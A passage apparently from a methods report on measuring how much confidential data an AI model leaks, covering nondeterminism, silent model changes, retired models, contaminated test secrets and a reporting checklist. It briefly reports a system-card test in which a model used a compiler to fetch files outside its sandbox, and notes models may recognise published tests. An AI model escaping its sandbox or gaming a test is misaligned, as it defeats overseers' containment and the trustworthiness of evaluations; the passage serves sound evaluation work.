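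Output can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits, and a server may change that order depending on how many requests it processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the reply. An office that runs its own model can use software that keeps the order constant, but it usually can't make a supplier do so. Temperature zero would also hide leaks that appear only in random samples, as the unlearning tests showed.

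A supplier can change the system behind a model's name without telling anyone. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier models by methods such as altering prompts, without informing the user. It reversed this within 48 hours, and requests that trigger its filters now go visibly to Opus 4.8. A tester should record the date, the exact version and which model answered each request. The tester should also run the same control prompts at the start and end of the test to detect changes, though a small set of prompts will miss small ones.

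Providers also retire models, which limits later experiments. On 15 May 2026, xAI retired the two Grok models that Fairoze and colleagues had tested, so later experiments, such as those on the wording of the confidentiality instruction, left both out. Without Grok 4.1 Fast, the follow-up work had only one resistant model to study, GPT-5.4 nano. Other researchers can try new decoders on a retired model's saved outputs, but they can't try new prompts. If a study includes a model with downloadable weights, they can always rerun that model, though it may leak differently from the commercial ones.

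Tools change as well, sometimes because testers have found a fault. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an outside test in which Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, used a compiler to fetch files from outside its sandbox. The testing partner fixed the fault before running Opus 5, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have done the same. The partner did learn that Fable 5 had done so, because it could search its earlier runs. Keeping a copy of the whole test environment would allow a fair comparison, but live services can't be copied, and an old environment may no longer resemble the one the office uses.

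Published test secrets may end up in the training data of later models. A model could then recognise the test, or repeat a planted value from memory instead of reading it in the mailbox. The tester should publish the program that generates the secrets and draw new values each time. Even with new secrets, a future model could recognise the test from other published details, such as the names, email addresses and scoring criteria in the two scenarios that Baek and colleagues published.

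Published reports change too. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it, changing the effort setting given for one result and the model's name on several figures. Anyone comparing results should note which version of a report they used.

### A reporting checklist

The office can report two results side by side: the calculated bound for the folders, and the experiment on replies.

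| Item | Bound: folders | Experiment: replies |
|---|---|---|
| Observer and channel | Contractor; folder or no action, at a fixed time | Outside recipients; text only |
| Items the model can read | All 40 | All 40, of which it read 25 per run |
| Permitted disclosures | None | None |
| Surrounding software | Version, settings and trusted parts | The same, with a saved copy of the tools |
| Result | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per message | 6 flagged replies in 100 runs (6%) |
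| Repetition | 200 messages, up to 464 bits a day | One message per run, no attacker |
| Uncertainty | None from sampling; any doubts about the list of outcomes | 2.8% to 12.5%, before correcting for the judge's mistakes |
| Model | Any | Exact version, dates, temperature and instructions |
| Secrets | Any | How the tester chose them, and the number of outputs about each |
| Missing runs | Not needed | Number of failed or unfinished runs, and how the tester counted them |
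| Choice of method | Not needed | Number of prompts and decoders tried, and whether the final score used fresh secrets |
| Scoring | Not needed | Judge, instructions and measured error rates |
| Checks | Scripted sender | Runs without secrets, and shuffled labels for any decoder |
| Records | List of outcomes and calculation | All outputs, scripts and the program that generates secrets |

The office can calculate the bound without a sample. If the supplier replaces the model, the office has to repeat the experiment but not recalculate the bound. If the office adds a fifth folder, the bound rises to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits per message, even if the model never uses that folder.
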